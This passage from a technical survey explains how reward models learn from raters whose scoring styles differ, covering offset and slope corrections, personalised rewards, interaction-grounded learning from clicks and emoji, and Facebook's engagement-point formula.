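PEBS reduces the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Correcting only the offset achieves most of this, reducing the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slope reduces it by 0.7%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the predicted rewards so that they carried no information about the answers. Someone who usually gives high scores will probably give another one, and a system can predict that without knowing anything about the answer.

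The improvement was 7.6% when PEBS predicted later scores from earlier ones, and 5.9% when Raj held back whole conversations. This suggests that some of the apparent habit came from the conversation rather than the person. Someone might give several high scores in one conversation because the models happened to be good at its topic.

PEBS beat the common line once it had five scores from a person, whereas separate lines needed 20 to match the common line. With three scores, PEBS did worse than the common line. Partial pooling with the right weights would not do worse on average, but PEBS has to estimate how reliable each person's line is, and three noisy scores provide little information for that. It also made predictions worse for 28% of people. Raj recommends checking the results for minority groups separately, because PEBS pulls people with few scores most strongly towards the average.

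Correcting for demographic groups would not be a good substitute. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted people's offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

The benefit varies between datasets. It was 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful texts were, but 1.2% on OASST2, a collection of assistant-style conversations that people wrote and rated. Raj also gives a formula that uses a short pilot study to predict the benefit. Its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure on four datasets with numerical ratings. On a fifth, where annotators chose from five degrees of preference, it predicted a benefit of 18%, but the true figure was 0.5%.

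PEBS can also fail if the reward model's predictions barely vary. Raj tested it on HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, by treating the five rating criteria as five raters. For the coherence criterion, PEBS reduced the error by 42% with a reward model built on Phi-3 but increased it by 171% with one built on Llama 3. The Llama model gave nearly the same score to every answer, and Raj considers this a likely cause but hasn't proven it. With real raters, PEBS reduced the error for all three reward models tested on PRISM and PluriHarms.

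Even a successful correction may not measure style. Suppose the shared reward model values detail and a participant cares only about politeness. If polite answers are no more detailed than rude ones, this person's scores won't rise with the predicted reward, and PEBS will estimate a slope near zero. The person would seem to use a narrow part of the scale, even if their scores ran from 0 to 100. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in people's values.

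### Estimating reliability along with the reward

Reliability raises a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues assume that all annotators share a reward function and let the rationality coefficient β depend on facts about the annotator. The reward weights and the coefficients that determine β multiply each other, so a search for the best combination can get stuck at a poor one. If either set stays fixed, however, the search for the other has no such traps. Their algorithm therefore alternates between the two:

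1. Start with a guess for both sets of numbers.
2. Keep the coefficients for β fixed and adjust the reward weights slightly, in the direction that makes the annotators' choices more probable.
3. Keep the new reward weights fixed and adjust the coefficients for β in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of comparisons grows, if the algorithm starts close enough to those values and errors in one set of estimates don't affect the other too strongly. The true values are unknown in real data, so nobody can check how close the starting point was.

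The method also gives confidence intervals, which depend on how quickly the observed choices become less probable as the estimates move away from their best values. The intervals for rewards are generally wider than they would be if β were known, because the same comparisons are used to estimate both the rewards and β. In simulations with five unknown numbers, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But with 600 comparisons, their average width was 1.26, while the true values lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so a typical interval included both positive and negative values.

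Liu and colleagues then turned PRISM's scores into 42,306 comparisons by treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. Compared with the baseline groups, β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. The interval for the older group, 0.277 to 0.289, is implausibly narrow because the calculation treats all the comparisons as independent. These comparisons came from about 1,500 people, who supplied about 28 each on average, and one person's comparisons reflect the same habits. They therefore give much less information about the effect of age than comparisons from 42,306 different people would.

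Older participants may have a higher β only because their tastes are closer to the shared reward function, not because they judge more carefully. Everyone with the same profile gets the same β. Raj's results concern a different aspect of style, but they suggest that such profiles miss most of the differences between individuals.

The intervals help readers judge whether a difference in reward is meaningful. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data didn't show which was better. For two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, all above zero. The better reply gave a full recipe, though for a version with tequila, while the other drifted into unrelated messages.

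Such intervals can also help a system choose an answer. Liu and colleagues had a language model write up to 128 answers to each question and picked the one whose interval had the highest lower limit. This is more cautious than picking the answer with the highest estimate, which may be high only by chance. A separate reward model gave the cautious choices higher average scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. Both methods used the same learned reward, so the experiment tests whether the intervals help, not whether letting β vary does.

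### Scales that raters choose themselves

PRISM gave everyone the same scale, whereas *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* let people make up their own. Eight participants rated short clips of two simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that tries to touch a target, and Hopper, a single leg that tries to hop forward. They could use two or more rating classes, and could add a lower class if they came across a worse clip. They used an average of 6.2 classes for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper, with individual totals between 4 and 12.

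Someone's 4 may be the top of their scale or the middle, so the researchers' algorithm, R4, uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it draws one clip from each class a person used and adds up the predicted reward over each clip. It then ranks the clips by these totals and compares the ranks with the person's classes:

loss = average of (predicted rank − class)²

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and it would be zero if the order were right. Ordinary ranks stay constant until two clips swap places, so they can't be used to work out which small changes to the model would help. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks that change gradually.

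Stretching a person's scale, even unevenly, does not change this loss as long as the classes stay in the same order. The researchers prove that, without rating errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that agree with the person's ordering. With random errors, R4 can still recover the order if better clips get higher ratings on average. Some participants put only one clip in a class. R4 then uses that clip at every step, so a mistake in rating it would have an unusually large effect.

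The researchers trained separate reward functions on each participant's 100 ratings, comparing R4 with an earlier method that assigns each rating class a fixed range of total reward. Hoppers trained with R4 scored 1,410 on the task's official measure, compared with 724 for the earlier method, and Reachers scored −28 compared with −45. This is good evidence for learning from the order of ratings when people choose their own scales. The comparison doesn't show whether personal rewards work better than a shared one, because neither method was also trained on the participants' combined ratings.

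Using only the order of the ratings also discards the size of the gaps between them. If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 9, the gap between 2 and 9 may mean that the last clip was far better, but R4 treats these ratings the same as 0, 1 and 2. The lost information matters if the robot has to decide whether a small chance of an excellent result is worth the risk of a poor one.

### Learning what each user wants

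Other researchers have used annotators' identities to learn differences in taste. Variational preference learning, introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, summarises a user's comparisons as a short list of numbers, with some uncertainty about each, and feeds the list to the reward model as an extra input. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* instead represents each user by weights on several shared features. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sort annotators into clusters. Sun and colleagues give a trained model a new user's choices as examples.

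| Method | What the system stores for each user | How it fits a new user | Labels per new user in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | A short list of numbers | A trained network computes the list from the user's comparisons | No new users |
| Reward features | One weight per feature, often 32 | Logistic regression, with the features fixed | 10 to 50 comparisons |
| Clustering | The user's cluster | It picks the cluster whose reward model best predicts the user's choices | No new users |
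| In-context adaptation | The user's past choices, and response times if available | It adds them to the model's input | 4 to 16 choices |

Reward features have the clearest measured benefit, but it was measured with simulated users. They predicted about 70% of newcomers' choices after ten comparisons. If likes and dislikes are equally common, every possible user has an exact opposite, so a single reward function can't predict more than half of choices correctly on average. The accuracy of reward features hardly fell as the population approached such an even split, so their advantage there is probably close to 20 percentage points. If nearly everyone liked the same properties, a single reward function would do much better and the advantage would be smaller.

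The features must be learned from data that distinguishes between raters. When the researchers trained one reward model for everyone and then fitted personal weights to its features, the personalized models did no better than the original. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices as examples, though this is weak evidence about current models.

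Reward features and Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning were about equally accurate, at 61.6% and 61.5%. The test used people or simulated users already in the training data, and it compared two personal models with each other, so it can't show how much either gained over a single reward for all users.

The researchers also tested reward features on a less artificial population by using existing reward models as the users. These models had learned from real people's preferences, but each represented an average over many people. In most cases, reward features matched or significantly beat a single reward after 50 comparisons. The two experiments used only eight and ten models, and the researchers removed comparisons on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. The average benefit would probably be smaller in a product, which also has to answer questions on which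 users mostly agree.

With real individuals, the gains so far are modest or hard to measure. Shashidhar and colleagues used data from 21 paid workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. A shared reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while separate models for two clusters reached 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and the paper reports no margins of error.

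Chance may explain much of the clustering. Shashidhar and colleagues represented each worker by 16 learned numbers and scored how similar each pair of workers was, where 1 means their numbers follow the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated. The most similar pair they point out scored 0.45. If all the numbers were random, about seven of the 210 possible pairs would score at least that high.

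Sun and colleagues used food choices by 42 people. Each option contained two foods, and the participant received one of them at random. With 16 example choices from participants who weren't in the training data, a small language model correctly predicted 63% of their further choices, or 71% if it also received response times. With only four examples, the figures were 58% and 61%. They combined several participants into each new "user", so an individual might be harder to predict.

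It is unclear how much personalisation helped in this experiment because there was no single reward function for comparison. The model also received each participant's ratings of the foods, so it had to learn only how each participant weighed two possible outcomes. Choosing the option with the higher average rating might work well without any example choices.

### When a personal reward absorbs style

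A personal reward model that allows for differences in taste but not in style has to attribute every difference between users to taste. Suppose a lenient and a strict rater both like longer answers and add 5 points for every hundred words. A single reward function that best fits both is 50 + 5L, where L is the length in hundreds of words. Its scores are 28 points too low for the lenient rater and 28 points too high for the strict one, but it ranks the answers correctly for both.

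Now suppose a developer keeps the 50 for everyone and fits a personal weight for length. The weight with the smallest squared error is

w = Σ L (score − 50) / Σ L²

This gives (−23 − 36 − 39)/14 = −7 for the strict rater's three scores in the table and (33 + 76 + 129)/14 = 17 for the lenient rater's.

| Length | Lenient rater's score | Strict rater's score | Single reward | Lenient rater's personal reward | Strict rater's personal reward |
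|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 83 | 27 | 55 | 67 | 43 |
| 200 words | 88 | 32 | 60 | 84 | 36 |
| 300 words | 93 | 37 | 65 | 101 | 29 |

The model has no other way to lower its predictions for the strict rater, so it gives length a negative weight. A chatbot that used these rewards would write long answers for one person and short answers for the other, although they have the same taste, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

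A personal offset would solve the problem here, because both weights would then come out as 5. But it would also treat a user who really is less satisfied as merely strict. Learning from comparisons avoids the error too, since the offset cancels when a person compares two answers. Reward features, clustering and variational preference learning all use comparisons, so they avoid this version of the problem.

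Differences in how raters use a scale can remain after their scores are converted to comparisons. Suppose a good answer and a mediocre one typically get scores 10 points apart from one rater and 20 points apart from another, and each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer turns the scores into comparisons, as Liu and colleagues did with PRISM, the good answer wins 76% of the time for the first rater and 92% for the second. Personal reward models for the two raters would then give reward differences of 1.2 and 2.5.

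The size of the difference affects what a chatbot does. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number τ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the two answers were equally likely at first and τ is 1, the chatbot gives the good one to the first rater 76% of the time and to the second 92% of the time. The second rater may care more about quality, or may simply use more of the scale. Because of the scale symmetry, the developer can't find out which is true by collecting more comparisons.

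Sun and colleagues' food experiment could have a related error, because the model's inputs include ratings from −10 to 10. Someone who rates two foods 2 and 4 may like them as much as someone who rates them 4 and 8. If these two people make the same choices, the first person's inferred weights must be about twice as large to make up for the smaller ratings.

### Which tests can reveal the mistake

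Predicting scores more accurately is poor evidence that a personal reward has captured someone's taste. In the example with the strict rater, the typical error falls from 28 points with the single reward to 10.6 with the personal one. A developer who compared only these errors would choose the personal reward, even though it orders every pair of answers wrongly and the single reward orders them all correctly.

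This also makes it hard to interpret a comparison between PEBS and P-GenRM, a personal reward model that groups similar users. When Raj held back whole conversations, P-GenRM reduced the error on PRISM by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for PEBS. P-GenRM may have learned more about users' tastes, or it may have another way of capturing how generously they score.

Checking how often the model predicts a user's choices correctly would reveal the strict rater's reversed preference, but not a wrong offset or scale. Raj proves that PEBS leaves this accuracy unchanged if every slope is positive, because a rising straight line keeps all answers in the same order. On PRISM, accuracy was 68.3% both with PEBS and with one line for everyone.

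Another measure, the probability that the model assigned to the choices people made, does depend on scale. PEBS improved a standard version of this measure by 5.7% on average, but a minority of users accounted for the gain and the typical comparison hardly changed. The offset cancels in comparisons, so the improvement must have come from the slopes. The new slopes predict choices better, but a slope can reflect strong preferences, consistent choices or a wide scale.

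A more accurate personal reward model doesn't necessarily produce a language model that serves the user better. Raj cites a study by Rezk and colleagues that found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between the accuracy of personal reward models and how well the resulting language models served users.

The choice of dataset matters as much as the choice of measure.

| Dataset | How it could help | Main limitation |
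|---|---|---|
| PRISM | It has scores from many identified people | People rated answers from their own conversations, so a high average may mean better answers |
| PluriHarms | It has 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, enough for everyone to have rated everything | People may sincerely disagree about what is harmful |
| Reacher and Hopper | Participants knew the goal, and each clip has an official score | It has only eight participants |
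| Reddit summaries | Forty workers gave about 3,750 comparisons each, on average | Comparisons contain no information about offsets |
| Simulated users with reward features | The researchers know exactly what each user wants | The users differ in taste but not in style |

Simulated users would allow the most direct test of whether feedback style distorts a learned reward. Researchers could create pairs of users with the same taste but different styles, train a personal reward model on each user's feedback, and compare how the two models rank a new set of answers. Any systematic disagreement would come from the difference in style. Researchers could then repeat the test with users who differ only in taste, to check that a correction for style doesn't remove real differences.

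Researchers could ask all of their human raters to score some of the same answers, including a few where taste should matter little. In PRISM, for example, one language model answered a question about who was president of South Africa with the name of a former president, while another gave the right name. If two raters both prefer the correct answer but score it 60 and 95, the gap is more likely to come from feedback style than a similar gap in scores for a poem would be. Even this comparison isn't perfect, since a rater who didn't know the answer might have preferred the shorter reply.

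## Inferring what each user's clicks and reactions mean

A higher score from an annotator nearly always means a better answer, but clicks, skips and emoji are harder to interpret. Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) is a family of methods that learn from such signals without deciding in advance what they mean. In each round, a recommender receives information about a user, shows one item and records the user's response. The response depends on whether the item satisfied the user, which is the reward, but the recommender never observes this directly. It has to learn what the responses mean while also learning which items to show.

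The robots that learned from unlabelled signals faced a similar problem, but they could check each task on a short list. A recommender can't list everything its users might want, so IGL has to make assumptions about what a signal can depend on. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, illustrate this need with a signal that only repeats who saw which item. The recommender already has this information, so the signal can't help it choose between two opposite accounts of what users like.

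### Signals that mean the same for every user

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, introduced the problem and made the strictest assumption, that signals depend only on the reward. All satisfied users then respond alike, whatever the item. The method looks for a decoder, which turns signals into estimated rewards, and a policy for choosing items. It picks the pair for which the policy's decoded reward exceeds that of random choice by the most. Under the assumption, this difference equals

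(V(policy) − V(random)) × Δ

where V is the true average reward. Δ measures how well the decoder works, from 1 for a perfect decoder to −1 for a perfectly reversed one.

Suppose each user likes one of ten items, so random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The best policy with the correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The worst policy with the reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the method picks the correct pair. With two items, both pairs would score 0.5. The method therefore distinguishes the correct decoder from the reversed one by assuming that random choices usually fail. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the strict assumption and uses a training objective designed to enforce it.

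The 2022 method allows signals to depend on the item as well. In one example, a computer displays its guess at the number a person is thinking of and reads the person's brain activity, which reflects both the sight of the number and the reaction to it. The first method fails here. Suppose the signal is the displayed digit after a wrong guess and the next digit after a right one, with 0 following 9. A signal of 5 could then mean a correct 4 or an incorrect 5. Perfect guessing produces each signal as often as random guessing does, so the first method gives it a score of zero. Always displaying 1 scores 0.8 if the decoder treats a signal of 1 as success, even though the guess is right only 10% of the time.

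Xie and colleagues solve this by learning a separate decoder for each item. They train each decoder together with a second function that predicts the reward from the context. The two functions should agree on real pairs of context and signal and disagree on shuffled pairs. This still leaves the reversal symmetry, which they break with reference policies whose success rate for each item is known to be well above or well below half. The method also requires equally satisfied users to respond to a given item in the same way.

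### How IGL-P interprets a signal

IGL-P, the personalised version by Maghakian and colleagues, lets signals depend on both the reward and the user. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates this with two pets. Lassie the dog wags her tail out of excitement about dinner, while Garfield the cat wags his out of outrage at getting kibble instead of lasagna. IGL-P can handle this difference, but it assumes that each pet's wagging means the same thing whatever the food.

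If users can differ in any way, IGL-P can't interpret one user's signal by comparing it with another's. Instead, it predicts which item the recommender showed, using only the user and the signal. Since the item affects the signal only through the reward, a signal that improves this prediction must contain information about the reward.

Let x be the user, a the item, y the signal and r the reward. Bayes' rule gives

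P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) × P(y | x, a) / P(y | x)

The probability of the signal can be split up by reward:

P(y | x, a) = Σ P(y | x, r) × P(r | x, a)

where the sum runs over the possible rewards. The item is missing from the first factor because of the assumption that a user signals the same reward in the same way for every item. A second use of Bayes' rule replaces P(y | x, r) / P(y | x) with P(r | x, y) / P(r | x), which leads to

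P(a | x, y) = Σ P(r | x, y) × [ P(r | x, a) P(a | x) / P(r | x) ]

The first factor, a reward decoder, gives the probability of each reward given a signal. The factor in brackets is based on a reward predictor, P(r | x, a), which gives the probability of each reward for an item.

The recommender can estimate the left-hand side from its own records, because it knows what it showed. But it can't recover the two factors on the right without further assumptions, for two reasons:

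- Swapping the labels of the rewards for any user leaves the sum unchanged.
- A clear signal of a mild preference can give the same product as an unclear signal of a strong one.

Maghakian and colleagues deal with the first problem by assuming that a user would be neutral about more than half of the items in a random selection. For the second, they assume that signals decode perfectly, so that each of a user's signals occurs with only one reward. After a neutral signal, only one term of the sum then remains:

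P(a | x, y) = P(neutral | x, a) P(a | x) / P(neutral | x) ≤ 2 P(a | x)

The inequality holds because P(neutral | x, a) is at most 1 and P(neutral | x) is more than one half. A signal that more than doubles an item's probability can't be neutral.

With ten equally likely items, each starts with a probability of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2. IGL-P counts a signal as a real reaction if it raises the probability of the item shown to 0.35, but treats it as neutral if it raises that probability only to 0.15.

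A rare signal can be meaningless. If someone clicks on 2% of items at random, a click doesn't change each item's probability of 0.1, so IGL-P ignores the clicks. AIhub's account says the method learns which signals are rare for each user, but it omits the condition that a signal must also change these probabilities.

The next table shows the results for a user who clicks on every item they like and no others, when the recommender chooses among ten items at random.

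| Items the user likes | Probability of each liked item after a click | Probability of each other item after no click | What IGL-P infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | A click means satisfaction |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 | A click means satisfaction |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither signal means anything |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 | No click means satisfaction |

In the last row, IGL-P would recommend the two items the user doesn't like. This could happen in a product if an earlier stage removed most of the unsuitable items.

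IGL-P is more tolerant of accidental clicks. Suppose a user always clicks on the one item they like out of ten, and clicks on each of the others 10% of the time. The probability that a given click was on the liked item is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.53, compared with 0.05 for each of the others. IGL-P counts the clicks on the liked item and ignores the accidental ones, even though the signals can no longer be decoded perfectly. It stops recognising clicks on the liked item only when the accidental rate exceeds 44%.

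Real recommenders don't choose items at random, so IGL-P weights its records to imitate random choice. With ten items, an item shown half the time gets a weight of 0.2, and one shown 2% of the time gets a weight of 5. One model learns to predict which item was shown from the user and the signal. A second model learns which items to show, treating the inferred rewards as real.

Both models take information about the user as input, so they don't need separate parameters for each user and can apply what they learn from one user to similar users. But IGL-P will probably misinterpret the feedback of someone whose recorded characteristics are typical but who uses signals in an unusual way.

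### Telling satisfaction from dissatisfaction

If users ignore most of what they see, strong dislike is as rare as strong approval and depends just as much on the item. A version of IGL-P with only two rewards, satisfied and neutral, treats both as satisfaction. In the 2022 workshop paper *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues report that this version sometimes optimised for obviously negative signals in real product data.

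The problem also appeared in simulations where users could like, dislike, click, skip or do nothing. The two-reward version improved steadily when users were either satisfied or not, but it alternated between pleasing and annoying users when some were indifferent and others actively dissatisfied.

IGL-P therefore adds a third reward of −1 for dissatisfaction, and developers must name at least one signal that satisfied users never give, such as a dislike. This signal is an anchor. It doesn't have to follow every bad experience, so a skip can still mean dissatisfaction. The method assigns rewards as follows:

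- If the signal doesn't more than double the item's probability, the reward is 0.
- If it does and the signal is the known negative one, the reward is −1/α.
- If it does and the signal is any other, the reward is 1.

Here α is the developers' estimate of how often a dissatisfied user gives the known negative signal. In the main simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. With α = 0.2, a dislike counts as −5 and a skip as 1. An item that always annoys the user has an average reward of 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it ranks below a neutral item even though most reactions to it count as positive. In the simulation, the three-reward version never optimised for dissatisfaction. It learned more slowly when dislikes were rarer but eventually performed well.

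The choice of α matters a great deal. If developers set it to 0.3 in this example, a dislike counts as −3.3 and the annoying item averages about +0.13, which is better than neutral. The method also uses the same α for everyone, although people differ in how readily they press "dislike". With α = 0.2, if a user presses the button only 10% of the time when annoyed, an item that always annoys them averages 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. If a user never presses it, annoying items score as well as satisfying ones. IGL-P might still learn what such people dislike from similar users, but otherwise it would recommend items that annoy them. The simulation varied the rate of dislikes only between runs, so it didn't test a population of users with different rates.

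### Users who reverse the meaning of words

Maghakian and colleagues used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, to test whether IGL-P can discover opposite feedback styles. The system receives data about the land, such as its elevation, and chooses a forest type. Its hidden reward is 1 if the choice is correct and 0 otherwise.

The researchers assigned each example to one of 100 simulated users, who responded to the system's choice with one of 100 words, half of them good and half bad. Half the users said good words after correct choices and bad words after incorrect ones, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers compare this reversal to how "terrific" once meant "inspiring terror". The system knew which user was speaking but had no information about the words or the two conventions.

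IGL-P represented each user and each word by two numbers. After training, these numbers separated the users into two distinct groups and the words into another two, matching the conventions. The system has only 400 numbers to learn for 10,000 combinations of user and word, which lets it share evidence between users. Once it has learned that a user reverses the usual meanings, it can interpret words that this user has never said.

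The test is easier than a real product because every user followed one of two exactly opposite conventions, without mistakes. The users also agreed about which choices were correct, since the right answer depended only on the land. The simulation therefore shows that IGL-P can recover differences in style when tastes are the same, but not that it can separate style from taste when both vary. Maghakian and colleagues also tested IGL-P on simulated readers of Facebook news and on data from an image-recommendation product, where they compared it with hand-designed rewards.

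### Proven limits on regret

IGL-P had no guarantee of finding good items from a limited number of interactions. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provided the first guarantees for signals that depend on the user. The guarantees limit regret, which is the total reward the best policy would earn minus the total the learner earns. They assume the reward is either 0 or 1, so they don't cover the version of IGL-P that includes dissatisfaction.

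They assume that each user's expected rewards for the K items add up to at most M, where M < K/2, and that the best item succeeds with probability at least θ, where θ > M / (K − M). Suppose a user enjoys one of ten items 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so that M = 1.8 and θ = 0.9. After a satisfied signal, the probability is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 for the best item and 0.1/1.8 ≈ 0.06 for each of the others. The doubling rule would therefore miss the times when the user enjoys one of the other nine.

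This error is harmless because it makes only the worse items look even worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that a threshold of θ/M, which is 0.5 here, never overestimates a reward and is always right about the best item. In practice, though, the learner has to estimate the probabilities, and if it estimates 0.49 instead of 0.5 for the best item, it infers a reward of 0 instead of 1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the threshold with a ramp. In this example, the inferred reward is 0 up to a probability of 0.31 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.5. An estimate of 0.49 gives a reward of 0.95, so a small error in the estimate changes the reward only slightly.

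Two algorithms use the ramp. The first shows random items for a while, learns a policy from the results and then follows it. The second also starts with random items to learn what the signals mean, but then keeps updating its policy, choosing items with higher estimated rewards more often. Over T interactions, the regret of both grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if the second has a suitable method for predicting rewards. The limit on average loss per interaction therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many interactions. With visible rewards, similar algorithms have regret proportional to √T, so halving the limit takes only four times as many. If the user likes only one item, reaching the same limit with ten times as many items to choose from takes about 100 times as many interactions.

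Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. After a correct guess, the signal was an image of the digit after the true one, and after a wrong guess, it was an image of the digit before. A picture of a 5 therefore meant "right" if the original image was a 4 and "wrong" if it was a 6. The second algorithm correctly identified 90.3% of new images with the ramp and 89.4% with a hard threshold, compared with 75.9% and 72.6% for the first. The researchers ran each version only four times, and the results varied by several points between runs, so the experiment is better evidence that the approach works than that the ramp makes a practical difference, although they call the improvement from the ramp clear.

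Conversations often take several steps before a user reacts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cases where the user gives one signal at the end. The bound on regret over T interactions becomes proportional to T^(3/4), so halving the average loss takes 16 times as many interactions. Some of the extra interactions are needed to learn how to reach each final situation often enough to interpret the signals there.

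The longer interactions also create an ambiguity, because a chatbot may reach a point where every possible reply is equally bad. The user's signal then gives no information about which reply it followed, so the method can't infer the reward. Developers have to supply its value, for example by setting the reward for a generic "I don't know" to 0.

In a three-step simulation, the signal matched the reward in 70% of episodes and was its opposite in the rest, depending on a context the learner could see. The algorithm's average reward approached 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729. It also reached 0.95 out of 1 on two-step restaurant and cinema bookings, in which a language model had written the incorrect options.

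### Reactions that depend on the content

All these personalised methods assume that each user expresses the same reward in the same way for every item. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false. Suppose a reader is neutral about ten news stories and presses the "sad" emoji only on the one about an earthquake. Seeing the emoji raises the probability that the reader was shown the earthquake story from 0.1 to 1. IGL-P would wrongly infer that the reader was satisfied and show more disaster stories. If developers had labelled the emoji as a negative signal, it would wrongly infer dissatisfaction instead. More data wouldn't help, because the reader's use of the emoji depends on the item.

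The 2022 method allows this kind of dependence but requires all users to respond alike. Letting signals depend on the user and the item in any way would again allow cases like the first example, in which the signal only shows which user saw which item. Maghakian and colleagues call this unrestricted case intractable and suggest looking for a limited form of dependence that a system could still learn.

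One option is for developers to name the features of the content that distort a signal. Long videos, for instance, take longer to watch whether or not people enjoy them. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, correct for this on YouTube Shorts, a service for short videos. Their model isn't a form of IGL, but it also treats watch time, likes and dislikes as imperfect evidence of a hidden value. For a signal such as a like, it predicts

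log-odds of the signal = baseline + contribution of the hidden value

The baseline depends only on the video's length, the user's general tendency to respond and the circumstances of the viewing session. Suppose one user likes 10% of videos and another likes 1%. If a video's hidden value adds 1 to the log-odds for both, the predicted chances of a like rise to 23% and 2.7%. The first user is still far more likely to like the video, but the model assigns it the same value in both cases.

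The hidden value has separate parts for how much people watch, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Signals with a known direction, such as dislikes and satisfaction surveys, keep the last part from being reversed. In three training runs, videos that users liked and videos that received negative feedback differed on this part by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations. The ranking formula leaves out how actively people respond because an active response can be positive or negative.

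In a live test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% compared with the existing system. The two differed in several ways, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from adjusting for users' habits. The adjustment also has the offset problem, because its baseline would treat someone who enjoys most videos as someone who presses "like" out of habit.

Chatbots receive similar signals, such as when a user copies an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and act on that preference. Not copying is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a trainer's silence, because the user may have disliked the answer or liked it without copying it.

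A written reply can carry more information than a click, since the user can explain what was wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a player who guesses coin tosses. The reply "miss" reveals only that the guess was wrong, but a comment that the coin seems to favour tails also helps with later guesses. The method relies on a verifier, a function that checks whether each possible explanation of the task fits the feedback. If one user writes "fine" when they are delighted and another writes it when they have given up, the verifier must already account for that difference.

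## Learned rewards compared with hand-designed ones

Developers can give every kind of signal a fixed number of points and promote whatever earns the most, rather than infer what each user's signals mean. Large companies have run products on such formulas for years. Some of the results are public because documents leaked or a company explained what had gone wrong.

### Fixed formulas in use

Facebook's ranking algorithm once counted an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" as five likes, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and so showed that a post had made a stronger impression. One employee asked at the time whether this weighting would fill people's feeds with controversial posts.

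In 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to report how many points Facebook assigned to different interactions.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

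Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group, but did not account for what a comment meant. A BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. If only half of those comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 240,000 likes.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In 2019 they confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Nieman Lab, when the company finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

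The formula had other problems besides misreading users' signals. Publishers and political parties changed what they posted to suit it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the formula. Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, and the formula slowed that decline. A system that interpreted every angry comment correctly would still have promoted arguments if the company wanted more comments.

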